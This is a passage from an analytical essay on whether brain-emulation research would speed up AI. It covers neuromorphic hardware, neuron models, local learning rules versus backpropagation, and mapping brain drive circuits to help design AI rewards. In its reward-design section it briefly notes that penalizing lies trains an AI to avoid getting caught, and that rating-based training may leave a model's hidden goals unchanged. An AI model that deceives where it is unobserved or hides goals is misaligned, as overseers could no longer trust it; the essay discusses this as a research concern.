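LineShine's processors also have matrix units, which Feng and colleagues used to save memory rather than to simulate neurons. Their program discards each neuron's list of synapses and recreates it whenever the neuron fires, using random numbers generated by the matrix units. Together with a more compact index, this method cut memory use to about 22% of the original in a test. It works only because the wiring was random. A program cannot recreate a real person's synapses from a random seed, so an emulation would have to store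 them all.

The low efficiency of these simulations shows how different they are from AI. The LineShine run sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. The mouse cortex run on Fugaku reached about 2% of what that machine can do. AI companies would not accept such low efficiency when they train a model, and they avoid it by choosing network designs that suit their chips.

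The communication code is the part of the LineShine software most likely to be useful elsewhere. Spikes produce enormous numbers of messages averaging 357 bytes, but the machine's network works best with several thousand bytes at a time, so Feng and colleagues bundle messages heading the same way. Because a real signal takes time to travel along an axon, the software can also send messages before the receiving neuron needs them. These changes improved performance by 59% to 262% over standard communication software.

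Feng and colleagues suggest using the same methods for sparse AI, in which only part of a network is active at once. The methods would probably help little with the sparse models that AI companies build now. These models usually switch off large blocks of the network and do ordinary matrix multiplication in the rest, so they don't produce many small messages. The methods would matter more if developers moved to networks whose individual units were mostly inactive.

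Brain simulation and AI are both held back by how slowly data moves compared with how fast chips can process it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. But AI companies already have a strong reason to fix this, and far more money to spend on it than neuroscientists do. Brain simulation is therefore more likely to benefit from progress in AI than the reverse, as it did with GPUs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern GPU can now run a simple model of a whole fly brain, and that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster.

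### Chips that imitate neurons

Neuromorphic chips avoid the mismatch by building some of the brain's features into the hardware. Many are event-driven, so a circuit does little until a spike reaches it. They also keep memory close to the processing, which reduces the data movement that slows down ordinary chips. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Storing the synapses of a human brain would take more than 1,300 such systems.

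Some designs copy the biology more closely. Stanford University's *Our Technology* describes a chip on which as few as eight transistors reproduce the behaviour of a population of ion channels. The transistors and the channels follow similar physical laws, so the chip does not have to calculate the channels' behaviour, and it runs in real time. This is an efficient way to model a neuron. But language models have no ion channels, so a chip that copies neurons more closely is likely to be less useful for existing AI.

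Rager and Webster argue that neuromorphic hardware could matter for AI, mainly by making trained models cheaper to run. They cite spiking systems that matched the best results on particular tasks while using far less energy. Their sources include work on recognising smells and detecting road lanes. The evidence dates from 2022 or earlier and concerns tasks much smaller than those of a modern language model.

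The energy saving also depends on most neurons being silent. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that event-driven simulation has less of an advantage in large, densely connected networks with many spikes, because keeping track of the events adds overhead. Most leading AI models are closer to this kind of network. To benefit from an event-driven chip, a developer would have to design and train a different kind of network, and give up software and hardware that companies have spent years improving.

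Rager and Webster also discuss in-memory computing, which does not require spikes. It stores a network's connection strengths in the same devices that do the multiplication. Ideally, the chip multiplies the whole table of strengths by a list of inputs in one step, however large the table is. Rager and Webster say this could improve speed and energy efficiency a hundredfold. Because AI already relies on table multiplication, this seems a more likely route to faster AI than hardware spikes. It also depends little on emulation research, since an engineer can build such a chip without knowing anything new about neurons.

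Rager and Webster are most interested in networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves and change with use, somewhat like a brain. These networks could be cheap to make, but researchers cannot yet control how they change well enough to train them. For now, a conventional computer would have to do the training.

A funder could therefore treat the chips separately from the rest of simulation engineering. Funding faster simulation of spiking neurons on existing supercomputers would probably do little for AI, but a new general-purpose chip could do more, particularly if it also multiplied matrices well. The Allen Institute lists more energy-efficient AI among the hoped-for benefits of brain emulation, so at least some people in the field would consider that spillover a success.

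### Mennen's case for worrying about neuron models

In an online discussion of emulation, Alex Mennen thought it plausible that better neuron models would help people build brain-inspired AI, while better brain scans would not.

The reasoning is that the brain's wiring evolved to suit its particular cells. A circuit that works well with branching neurons, each with its own timing and local spikes, may work badly with the simple units in an AI network. In that case, engineers who have only the wiring are better off designing their own circuits, but an accurate neuron model would let them use the brain's circuit with the kind of cells it evolved for. Mennen acknowledged some uncertainty about this, particularly after Branwen brought up brain imitation learning, which does not copy the wiring.

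Real and artificial neurons differ. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the computational neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls artificial neural networks "huge simplifications". Yu and colleagues got weak results when they put a fly larva's wiring into an AI system with very simple units. Those results also fit Mennen's view, but they fit equally well with the view that a fly's wiring is of no use to AI, whatever neuron model is used.

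Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training networks with real and scrambled wiring on the same task, first with simple units and then with increasingly realistic neurons. If Mennen's argument is right, the advantage of the real wiring should grow as the neurons become more realistic. Fly connectomes and trainable neuron simulators already exist, so the experiment would not be very expensive.

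If Mennen is right, scanning is safe only while neuron models remain poor. A good neuron model would make every existing brain map more useful at once, so a funder who paid for scans because of Mennen's argument would be relying on nobody else developing one.

The main evidence against Mennen's view is that a good neuron model, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, has been available for more than seventy years, yet the leading AI systems still use much simpler units. This may be partly because realistic neurons were hard to train, which is now changing. But there are other reasons to expect little from them. If each branch of a neuron adds up its own inputs and fires its own local spikes, one detailed neuron acts like several simple ones, so a developer can get a similar effect by adding more simple units. Spikes may also reflect a biological constraint that computers don't have. Neurons had no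 other fast way to send signals over long distances, whereas a computer can send any number.

### Simulating the parts without understanding the whole

Byrnes objects more broadly to worrying about simulation, arguing in the forum debate with a critic of emulation research that copying a system's components without understanding them is hopelessly slow. According to Byrnes, the fastest modern computer could not run Pong, the 1972 arcade game, in real time by simulating the individual transistors in the game's chips, but a programmer who understands the game can make it run on almost anything. Byrnes concludes that the logic of the brain's algorithm is what matters for AI, and that detailed models of the brain's parts will not supply it.

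The large simulations suggest that "hopelessly slow" is too strong for brains. A simulation of a mouse cortex with hundreds of compartments per neuron already runs at most 32 times slower than real time, and djbinder estimates that a large AI data centre could simulate a human brain in real time. Simulating transistors is more like simulating a neuron's individual molecules, which is hopeless at the scale of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that simulations of single atoms in an ion channel typically cover less than a millionth of a second.

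Byrnes's argument about computation is better supported. Djbinder cites a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. Simulating the neurons and synapses step by step would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 14,000 times as much. If Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right, most of the computation in a simulation goes into reproducing biology rather than thinking, and someone who understood the brain's algorithm could leave out nearly all of that computation.

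The cost also weakens the idea that people could improve an emulation without understanding it. One forum post suggests making random changes to an emulated brain and keeping those that increase its intelligence. At $40,000 an hour, testing a thousand variants for a hundred hours each would cost $4 billion, and evolution usually takes far more than a thousand attempts.

Brain-inspired AI could use realistic neurons without simulating a whole brain, so Byrnes's objection does not fully answer Mennen. By djbinder's figures, a network of a million five-compartment neurons needs about 3.5 trillion operations a second, not counting its synapses. One H100 could run nearly twenty such networks in real time. But training one would be much slower than training an ordinary network, because showing it one picture for a tenth of a second takes a thousand simulation steps, and the developer would have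 to repeat this for millions of pictures. Realistic neurons would need to learn from far fewer examples to make up for that.

That depends on learning, which neuron models of this kind do not address. A developer who adopted them would still have to train the network with existing AI methods. Mennen's worry would be much more serious if "better neuron models" included a working account of how synapses learn.

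## Theories of how the brain learns

An account of how the brain learns would probably be the easiest product of emulation research for an AI company to use. A wiring map is no use without a neuron model, and a neuron model still needs training. A learning rule might take only a few hundred lines of code, and a company could run it on existing chips and apply it to text or video without modeling the rest of the brain. Once the rule was published, anyone could copy it at almost no cost and nobody could withdraw it.

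Many people who worry about spillover therefore worry mainly about learning. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes wishes everyone would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until AI safety research is much further along. The critic of emulation research who doubted that short-lived imitations would be useful adds that a project can't stay safe by leaving learning out.

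The worry is justified only if the brain's learning method is simple enough to find, better than what AI developers already have, and easy to use once found.

### Local rules and backpropagation

A learning rule is local if the change in a connection depends only on what is present at that connection, such as its current strength and the activity of the two cells it joins. The best-known example is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Bi and Poo described in 1998. If Δt is the time of the receiving cell's spike minus the time of the sending cell's spike, a common form of the rule for the change in strength, Δw, is:

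Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ) if Δt is negative

Suppose A₊ is 1% of the synapse's strength, A₋ is 1.2% and τ is 20 milliseconds. If the receiving cell fires 10 milliseconds after the sending cell, the synapse gets 0.61% stronger. If it fires 40 milliseconds after, the synapse gets 0.14% stronger. If it fires 10 milliseconds before, the synapse gets 0.73% weaker.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the animal did well. Some versions add a third factor, such as a pulse of dopamine, that allows the change only when things have gone better than expected. Byrnes thinks a rule of this kind is easily enough to train one layer of neurons. Training several layers is harder, because a synapse in an early layer affects behaviour only through thousands of other cells.

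Backpropagation solves this problem in artificial networks by starting from the error in the final answer and calculating how much each connection contributed to it. Take a chain of two connections with strengths w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. An input of 1 gives the middle unit an activity of 0.5 and produces an output of 1. If the right answer is 1.5, the output is 0.5 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the changes are:

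Δw₂ = 0.1 × error × middle activity = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

Δw₁ = 0.1 × error × w₂ × input = 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.1

The output rises to about 1.2. But the change to the first connection depended on the error at the output and on the strength of a different connection. In a deep network, the change would depend on all the connections between the first one and the output.

Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do backpropagation. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) lists the usual objections: the feedback connections would have to be exactly as strong as the forward ones, an error signal would have to travel back through the whole network, and the forward and backward signals would have to take turns. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), a review, adds that real circuits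 run continuously, without separate phases for acting and learning. A theory of learning would mainly have to explain how the brain improves many layers of synapses without backpropagation.

### How uniform the cortex is

Byrnes's fullest case for the danger is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Like Byrnes's argument about connectomes, it starts from the view that the cortex's 100 million or so repeating units all run much the same learning algorithm. Byrnes calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and argues that language models lack it. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed on the savannah.

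Byrnes expects that if someone worked out the algorithm, one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. Byrnes says the forecast *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step.

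The idea of a common cortical algorithm is much older than this argument. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. It contrasts this idea with the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialised modules, each shaped by evolution. Byrnes names the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as likely opponents. But *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk magazine on Byrnes's theory, describes cortical uniformity as popular in neuroscience.

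The best evidence for uniformity is that areas of cortex with functions as different as vision, language and movement planning have similar layers and cell types. A single learning algorithm could produce all these abilities from different inputs, just as transformers can learn to generate text, images or music. Byrnes also points to the gradual transition between the older cortex, which has three layers, and the newer cortex, which has six. This suggests that the two use related algorithms, because unrelated ones would be unlikely to have a working version at every step between them.

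Cortical areas do differ in their number of layers and the shapes of their neurons, and one 2016 study divided the human cortex into 180 distinguishable areas. Byrnes accepts this but thinks the areas run the same algorithm with different settings and large-scale wiring. If he is right, someone who fully understood one area would already understand much about the rest.

Even if that is right about the biology, it may understate what an AI developer would need. Older recurrent networks and transformers both learn by backpropagation, but the switch to transformers made modern language models possible. If the cortex's settings and wiring matter as much as that switch did, a learning rule would be only part of the discovery. Byrnes replies that developers could copy those details from the existing neuroscience literature, and that some of them probably aren't necessary for intelligence.

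Byrnes also argues that the algorithm must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. This is weak evidence, because a gigabyte of plain text would fill more than 300,000 pages. Even though much of the genome describes other parts of the body, it has room for a very complicated algorithm.

The cortex seems more likely than not to be at least loosely uniform, and Byrnes says the argument that its algorithm can be found does not depend on strict uniformity. Uniformity would make a successful theory of learning more useful to AI developers, because the theory would apply to almost all of the cortex, but it would make further maps of the cortex less useful to them.

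### Predictive coding and its relation to backpropagation

Researchers have proposed many ways for a brain to get the benefits of backpropagation with local learning rules, and have tested some on ordinary AI tasks. Predictive coding has the most theoretical support. In it, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the neurons adjust to reduce the errors.

The chain of two connections shows how it works. During training, the computer fixes the input x at 1 and the output y at the right answer, 1.5. The middle unit's activity, z, then settles at the value that makes the total error as small as possible:

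F = ½(z − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂z)²

With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, this happens at z = 0.7. The remaining errors are 0.2 at the middle unit and 0.1 at the output. Each connection then changes in proportion to the error just after it and the activity just before it:

Δw₁ = 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02

Δw₂ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007

Both connections get stronger, though by less than under backpropagation. Neither change requires information from the other end of the network. But the middle unit has to settle first, and in this version it relies on feedback through a link exactly as strong as w₂, so at least one biological objection remains. A conventional computer also needs many small steps to find the settled values.

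Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) showed in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* that the two methods become nearly the same in networks much wider than they are deep. For simplified linear networks, they proved that the relative difference between the two methods' changes shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. They then tested an image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a small transformer on Shakespeare's text. In the wide networks, the two methods' changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction once the activity had settled.

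Those experiments ran for only 100 training steps, partly because settling took so much computation, with the deepest models needing up to 100,000 settling steps to converge. The result is still important for spillover because the cortex has the right shape for it, with 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and only about six layers. If the brain learns by predictive coding, its learning method may be close to the one AI companies already use. Confirming this would be a great discovery in neuroscience but would give AI developers little reason to change anything.

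Predictive coding has sometimes learned in fewer updates than backpropagation. Innocenti and Bogacz found that the one setting in which theory explains this advantage becomes unstable as networks get wider or deeper.

### Tests on images and language

Until recently, brain-derived methods worked only on small problems. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the results were competitive with other methods. Earlier networks of that depth had failed because signals faded or exploded between layers and because the network's activity took extremely long to settle. μPC fixed the signal problem by scaling the connections, but settling remained hard. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (October 2025) still described large datasets such as ImageNet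 as the main challenge.

Eight months later, researchers at the chip company Rain AI had trained a network on full-size ImageNet. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined predictive coding with a second method, equilibrium propagation. In its simplest form, a network first settles on an answer by itself. The trainer then nudges the output slightly toward the right answer and lets the network settle again. Each connection changes according to the difference in local activity between the two states:

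Δw = (learning rate / size of nudge) × (joint activity after nudge − joint activity before)

If the nudge and the learning rate are both 0.1, and the product of the two cells' activities rises from 0.30 before the nudge to 0.32 after it, the connection gets stronger by 0.02.

Kerjan and colleagues' 10-layer network left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 13.23% of the pictures, compared with 12.2% for the same design trained by backpropagation. A gap this small removes the most common reason for dismissing such methods. But the network is old-fashioned. Its error rate falls between those of the 2012 and 2013 winners of the annual ImageNet contest (15.3% and 11.7%), so the new result is about thirteen years behind what engineers achieved with backpropagation.

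*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) collects the largest results for several other families of methods. The table combines some of these results with others from the individual papers.

| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-only local rule, 5 layers | Handwritten digits | 95% correct |
| Predictive coding, 128 layers | Digits and clothing | Competitive with backpropagation |
| Predictive coding, about 15 layers | Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version) | Approaches backpropagation |
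| Dendrite-inspired local rule | Small photographs and part of ImageNet | Competitive with backpropagation |
| Equilibrium propagation, 10 layers | Full ImageNet | 13.23% error, against 12.2% |

The first row comes from *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026), whose method uses no backward signals. Its score is modest, since conventional networks usually get more than 98% of these digits right. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) found that a small gap remained for its own local rule even when backpropagation trained the output layer. Like much of this research, that work aimed more for biological realism than for accuracy.

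Some methods reach the same accuracy only with much more computing. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a form of predictive coding designed to match backpropagation exactly needed about 100 times as much. The paper also reports that QKFormer, a spiking network, got 85.65% of ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, far better than the networks in the table. QKFormer's signalling is brain-like, but its developers trained it with an engineering method, a version of backpropagation adapted to spikes.

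No brain-derived learning rule has trained a competitive large language model. The closest attempt among recent work is *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which describes a language model with sparse, synapse-like connections that change as it processes text. Its developers normally train it with backpropagation through time, in which error signals also travel back through earlier steps in a sequence. When they stopped sending error signals back through earlier steps, the model could still handle some language but could no longer match concepts between languages. Its loss on translation tasks, where lower is better, rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05. A model that predicted each letter only from the one before it would score about 2.4. These preliminary tests don't rule out a better result, since nobody had tuned the model for this kind of training.

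Memory is also where local rules might have an advantage. A conventional network that trains on a new task often overwrites what it learned from an old one. Innocenti and Bogacz's paper cites a 2024 study in which predictive coding did better than backpropagation at continual learning, which means learning new things one after another without losing the old ones. The larger tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly measured accuracy on fixed datasets, where backpropagation is strongest. They show that brain-derived methods can come close to it there, but not whether they are better at tasks it handles badly, such as continual learning.

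### Abilities that still favour the brain

Backpropagation may already be a better learning method than the brain's. A synapse can use only the signals that reach it, whereas a computer can send the exact strength of any connection anywhere in the network, and backpropagation takes full advantage of this. The brain's local learning rules may have evolved because they provide part of the same benefit in cells that can't do backpropagation's calculation. If so, copying them would make an AI running on ordinary chips learn less well.

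The brain also doesn't use very deep networks, perhaps because it can't. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, explains in Antikythera's *7 Ourselves* that neurons are so slow that a signal often has time to cross only a few synapses before an animal must act. Deep learning systems can use hundreds of layers. This means that part of the brain's design is a response to a problem that computers don't have, though it doesn't show which system learns better.

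People still learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for ten hours a day would take in about 660 million words by the age of 20. Llama 3's training text contained about 11 trillion words, roughly 17,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the model learned more facts than any person knows and the word count leaves out everything a person sees and touches. The gap is still so large that a method for closing it would be valuable to any AI company running short of good data.

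The Astera Institute's *Neuro-AI* lists other gaps, including adapting continuously to a changing environment, working out which of many actions led to a rare reward, and planning at several levels at once. The institute, which funds research on brain-inspired AI, measures its progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. It also points out that the brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks large AI models are genuinely intelligent, says in the Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas* that some things people don't yet understand about brains "would be very helpful to our models".

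It is less clear how many of these advantages come from the learning rule. A child chooses what to look at, asks questions and gets immediate feedback from the physical world. Evolution has also set up the brain's large-scale wiring and the drives that direct its attention. Without these, the rule might need nearly as much data as backpropagation. Researchers could test this by giving both methods the same network and the same limited experience, and holding everything else constant. The ImageNet result makes such experiments more practical than they were in 2025.

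Byrnes believes the remaining gap reflects a fundamental limit, because a system that learns mainly by imitating human text can't easily go far beyond that text. Deaf children in Nicaragua, by contrast, created a new sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. Byrnes doubts a language model trained on no grammatical text would ever do that.

Some later events weaken the argument. Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that a simple idea can take people a very long time to find. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the hypothesis. The comparison still holds, since the problem was eventually solved, but it is hard to maintain that current AI has a ceiling near existing human knowledge when AI contributes to results that no human had reached. AI can become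 extremely capable by other means even if a gap in learning efficiency persists.

### From a published algorithm to a working AI

Suppose the brain's algorithm really is much better than current methods. A rough calculation shows why Byrnes expects it to be cheap to use. On Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second would match the brain's cognitive work, 20 years of human experience would take:

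10^15 operations per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 6.3 × 10^23 operations

Training a brain-like system would take around 440,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At $2 an hour, this would cost less than $1 million. Byrnes thinks the brain does even less useful computation than this estimate assumes. On either estimate, thousands of companies, universities and individuals could afford to train such a system, and governments could not control the technology by monitoring a few giant data centres.

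The calculation assumes that a computer could learn as much from each operation as a brain does. That assumption can fail badly for predictive coding, which suits billions of cells working at the same time but can be slow on a chip that has to imitate their settling step by step. Innocenti and Bogacz's paper suggests that the largest savings would probably require analog hardware, in which the physical circuit does the settling. Needing new hardware would slow the algorithm's spread, because new chips take years to develop and not everyone could buy them.

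Byrnes's estimate of zero to 30 person-years rests partly on a comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of research to get such a program to the level of a good human player, but little more than extra training to get it from there to far beyond any human. Byrnes also expects developers who get stuck to find help in the roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

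The history of brain-derived methods looks different. An influential version of predictive coding appeared in 1999 and equilibrium propagation in 2017, but neither was scaled to ImageNet until 2026. Knowing the equations did not make the methods easy to use. Byrnes could fairly answer that nobody has shown either to be the brain's actual algorithm. Byrnes's test for a correct and complete theory of the cortex is whether it could be turned into a program that does everything the cortex does, and no existing theory comes close to passing.

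This reply makes the 30-person-year estimate hard to check, because if every theory that takes decades of engineering is considered wrong, only the right theory can count as evidence. The estimate also covers only the work done after a new kind of AI is already doing something impressive, and Byrnes agrees that most of the work comes before that. A funder should probably treat a sudden leap as possible but not expect a new learning rule to produce one.

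AI developers could also find a better learning rule without studying the brain. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) notes that many classical rules are short formulas built from a few local quantities, such as a connection's strength and the activity on either side of it. Its program generates a list of possible terms for each layer and learns how much weight to give each one. Such rules could let layers update at the same time and reduce the amount of data chips have to move between them.

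If a search like this can find the brain's algorithm, or one equally good, a neuroscience discovery would make such an algorithm available only a little sooner. Byrnes doubts that language models will make the breakthrough by themselves, and expects them to remain useful research tools, like search engines. That looks too pessimistic given METR's findings on how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Brain data could still narrow the search considerably by showing which quantities a real synapse responds to and over what period.

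### The cost of measuring learning rules

Measuring how synapses change during learning is one of the hardest jobs in emulation research. A change may begin within seconds, but making it last can involve gene activity and new proteins over hours, and new connections form over days or weeks. Researchers would need to follow individual synapses in an intact brain throughout, so they can't use scanning methods that destroy the tissue.

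Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens when researchers stimulate cells in standard ways in a laboratory. Nobody knows how well these models describe the irregular activity of a living brain. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs affect learning, but most models leave them out.

Inferring the rule from recordings of whole brain regions would be much easier, but djbinder is very sceptical of it because many different rules could produce the same average activity. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, for example, compared networks trained by four learning rules with functional MRI scans of people looking at pictures. At high resolution, an untrained network matched the first area of visual cortex better than one trained with backpropagation. A close match with a brain scan is therefore weak evidence of how the brain learned.

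Djbinder's alternative is to grow neurons from stem cells. Technicians would stimulate a neuron of a known type, wait for a set time, then preserve it and measure its molecules. Each measurement would give one before-and-after example and cost $30 to $100, not counting equipment. The table gives djbinder's estimates for programmes lasting about a year.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cell-culture systems | Total cost |
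|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5 billion to $10 billion |

A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its neighbours. If the rules depend heavily on context, the number could reach 100 million or more, and the programme would cost more than djbinder's $4 billion estimate for scanning a human brain. Each batch of neurons also needs one to three months to mature, a delay that more money would not remove. Cells in a dish may also learn differently from cells in a brain.

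Simulating the molecules would avoid the need to grow living cells in a dish, and would show every step of a change instead of only its result, but it is far more expensive now. Djbinder cites a simulation of about 1,000 molecules at a single synapse that took roughly 2,400 processor-hours to simulate ten seconds. A simulation long and detailed enough to capture lasting change would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, so a million of them would cost at least $20 billion. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the cost, and AI is more likely to speed up the simulations than the growth of living cells.

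An AI developer would not need all this data. An emulation of a particular person has to get the rules right for every important type of cell, or the copy's personality might gradually change as it learned. A developer needs only the part that makes learning work. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that neurons probably have dozens of minor functions that evolution uses now and then, and that explaining them all could be an almost endless task. An AI developer could ignore most of them. If the essential rule exists and is simple, a programme costing a few million dollars might find it long before an emulation project had what it needed.

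But precise measurements of single synapses may still not reveal the brain's learning algorithm. Researchers have had a good description of spike-timing-dependent plasticity since 1998, but have not been able to work out from it how the brain coordinates changes across many layers. The same molecular process can also serve very different purposes. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the mouse more aggressive after it wins several fights. The circuit changes with experience, but works more like a counter than a general learning system. Theorists would have to combine the measurements with an idea of the whole network's objective. A large dataset would make that easier, because they could quickly discard every learning rule that predicted the wrong changes.

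## Why the brain region studied may matter as much as the method

A microscope that maps visual cortex can also map the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst, sex and aggression. Byrnes wants researchers to stop working out how the cortex learns, but one of the projects he is most enthusiastic about is mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem. He expects such maps to help people make AI safe but to do little to make it more capable. If he is right, two projects that use the same equipment can differ greatly in how much they speed up AI.

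### Regions that learn and regions that steer

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region has to learn its function. The Learning Subsystem is more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits, which control reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps and supply the drives that make food pleasant to a hungry animal.

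There is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites experiments in which activating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. It also cites patients who felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous, when doctors stimulated these regions.

Drives matter for AI because they affect what the rest of the brain learns. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may use similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel finds burying nuts rewarding and the person finds social status rewarding. What an AI system learns also depends on what is rewarded when it is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing,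 and that would become extremely good at losing if the signs were reversed.

Choosing a reward is much harder outside games. A penalty for lying, for example, can apply only to lies that someone detects, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Nobody knows what reward would make a powerful AI agent care about people. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that human social instincts show a suitable reward is possible, since they make many people care about one another. He wants researchers to understand those instincts before anyone works out the cortical learning algorithm. Otherwise, developers could have a brain-like learner without knowing how to give it decent motives.

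AI developers could ignore most of the steering circuits, such as one in the brainstem that Chen and Macosko describe, which coordinates dozens of muscles during swallowing and adjusts them to the animal's breathing. Even social instincts seem unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes points out that high-functioning sociopaths appear to lack some of them and still understand the world well.

### A few thousand cell groups, ten a year

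Byrnes describes the steering regions as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten more groups each year. If there are 3,000 groups, characterising them all would take 300 years at that rate, and finishing in 20 years would require working fifteen times as fast.

Studying a single group of neurons can take a lot of work. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) catalogued the cells in one part of the mouse hypothalamus by gene activity and position, and identified a group that helps a mouse feel full. Silencing these neurons made mice gain weight. The neurons reduce feeding through fibres that run to a particular part of the brainstem. Hunger is one of the better-studied drives because of its link to obesity, and few researchers have a comparable reason to study the circuits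 behind friendship or guilt.

Byrnes's solution is a connectome, which would show the inputs and outputs of every group at once. Researchers could then choose which groups to study by hand. If only 150 of the 3,000 groups mattered for kindness and the connectome helped researchers pick them out, studying those groups at ten a year would take 15 years.

That case is optimistic, because a map doesn't come with labels on the neurons responsible for compassion. To find them, researchers would need a theory of what to look for and then experiments on living animals. Byrnes has some hypotheses, but he suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. Researchers might therefore learn more from a mouse map about how innate drives work in general than about human kindness.

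### The proposal to map five brains

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment* proposes a project along these lines and asks the US Congress for $150 million over five years. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, and Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, wrote the proposal, which was published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The money would go through the National Science Foundation to a temporary non-profit, which would map five whole brains and publish the results openly.

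Marblestone and Payne want to map a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, which they chose for their different social instincts. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. The maps would label cell types and synapses as well as wiring.

About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million for staff, supplies and computing, an average of $30 million per brain. The Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse brain was far higher, and most of it was for proofreading, so the proposal is affordable only if proofreading becomes almost automatic. Payne's organisation is developing the protein barcodes meant to achieve this, so the people who wrote the proposal have a professional interest in an optimistic answer.

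The schedule is also optimistic. The organisation would publish a ten-cubic-millimetre sample in the first year and a complete male mouse brain, fifty times larger, by the end of the second, but Schons expects the first mouse map alone to take about five years. The organisation would focus on labelling reward circuits in the third year and add the other three species in the fourth.

The project's main purpose is to help people design better rewards for AI. AI companies now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes a model's behaviour without changing its hidden goals. Mammals have many reward signals that sometimes compete, which Marblestone and Payne think helps keep impulses in check. Comparing species might show which parts of this reward system all mammals share and which vary with social behaviour. For example, a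 circuit found in the vole but not in the mouse might be part of the drive to bond with a mate.

One vole is not enough to establish that, because individual voles differ. Voles and mice also differ in many ways unrelated to pair bonding, so a map of the meadow vole, a close relative that does not usually form lasting pairs, would make a cleaner comparison. The five maps would probably be more useful for choosing experiments than for settling how any social drive works.

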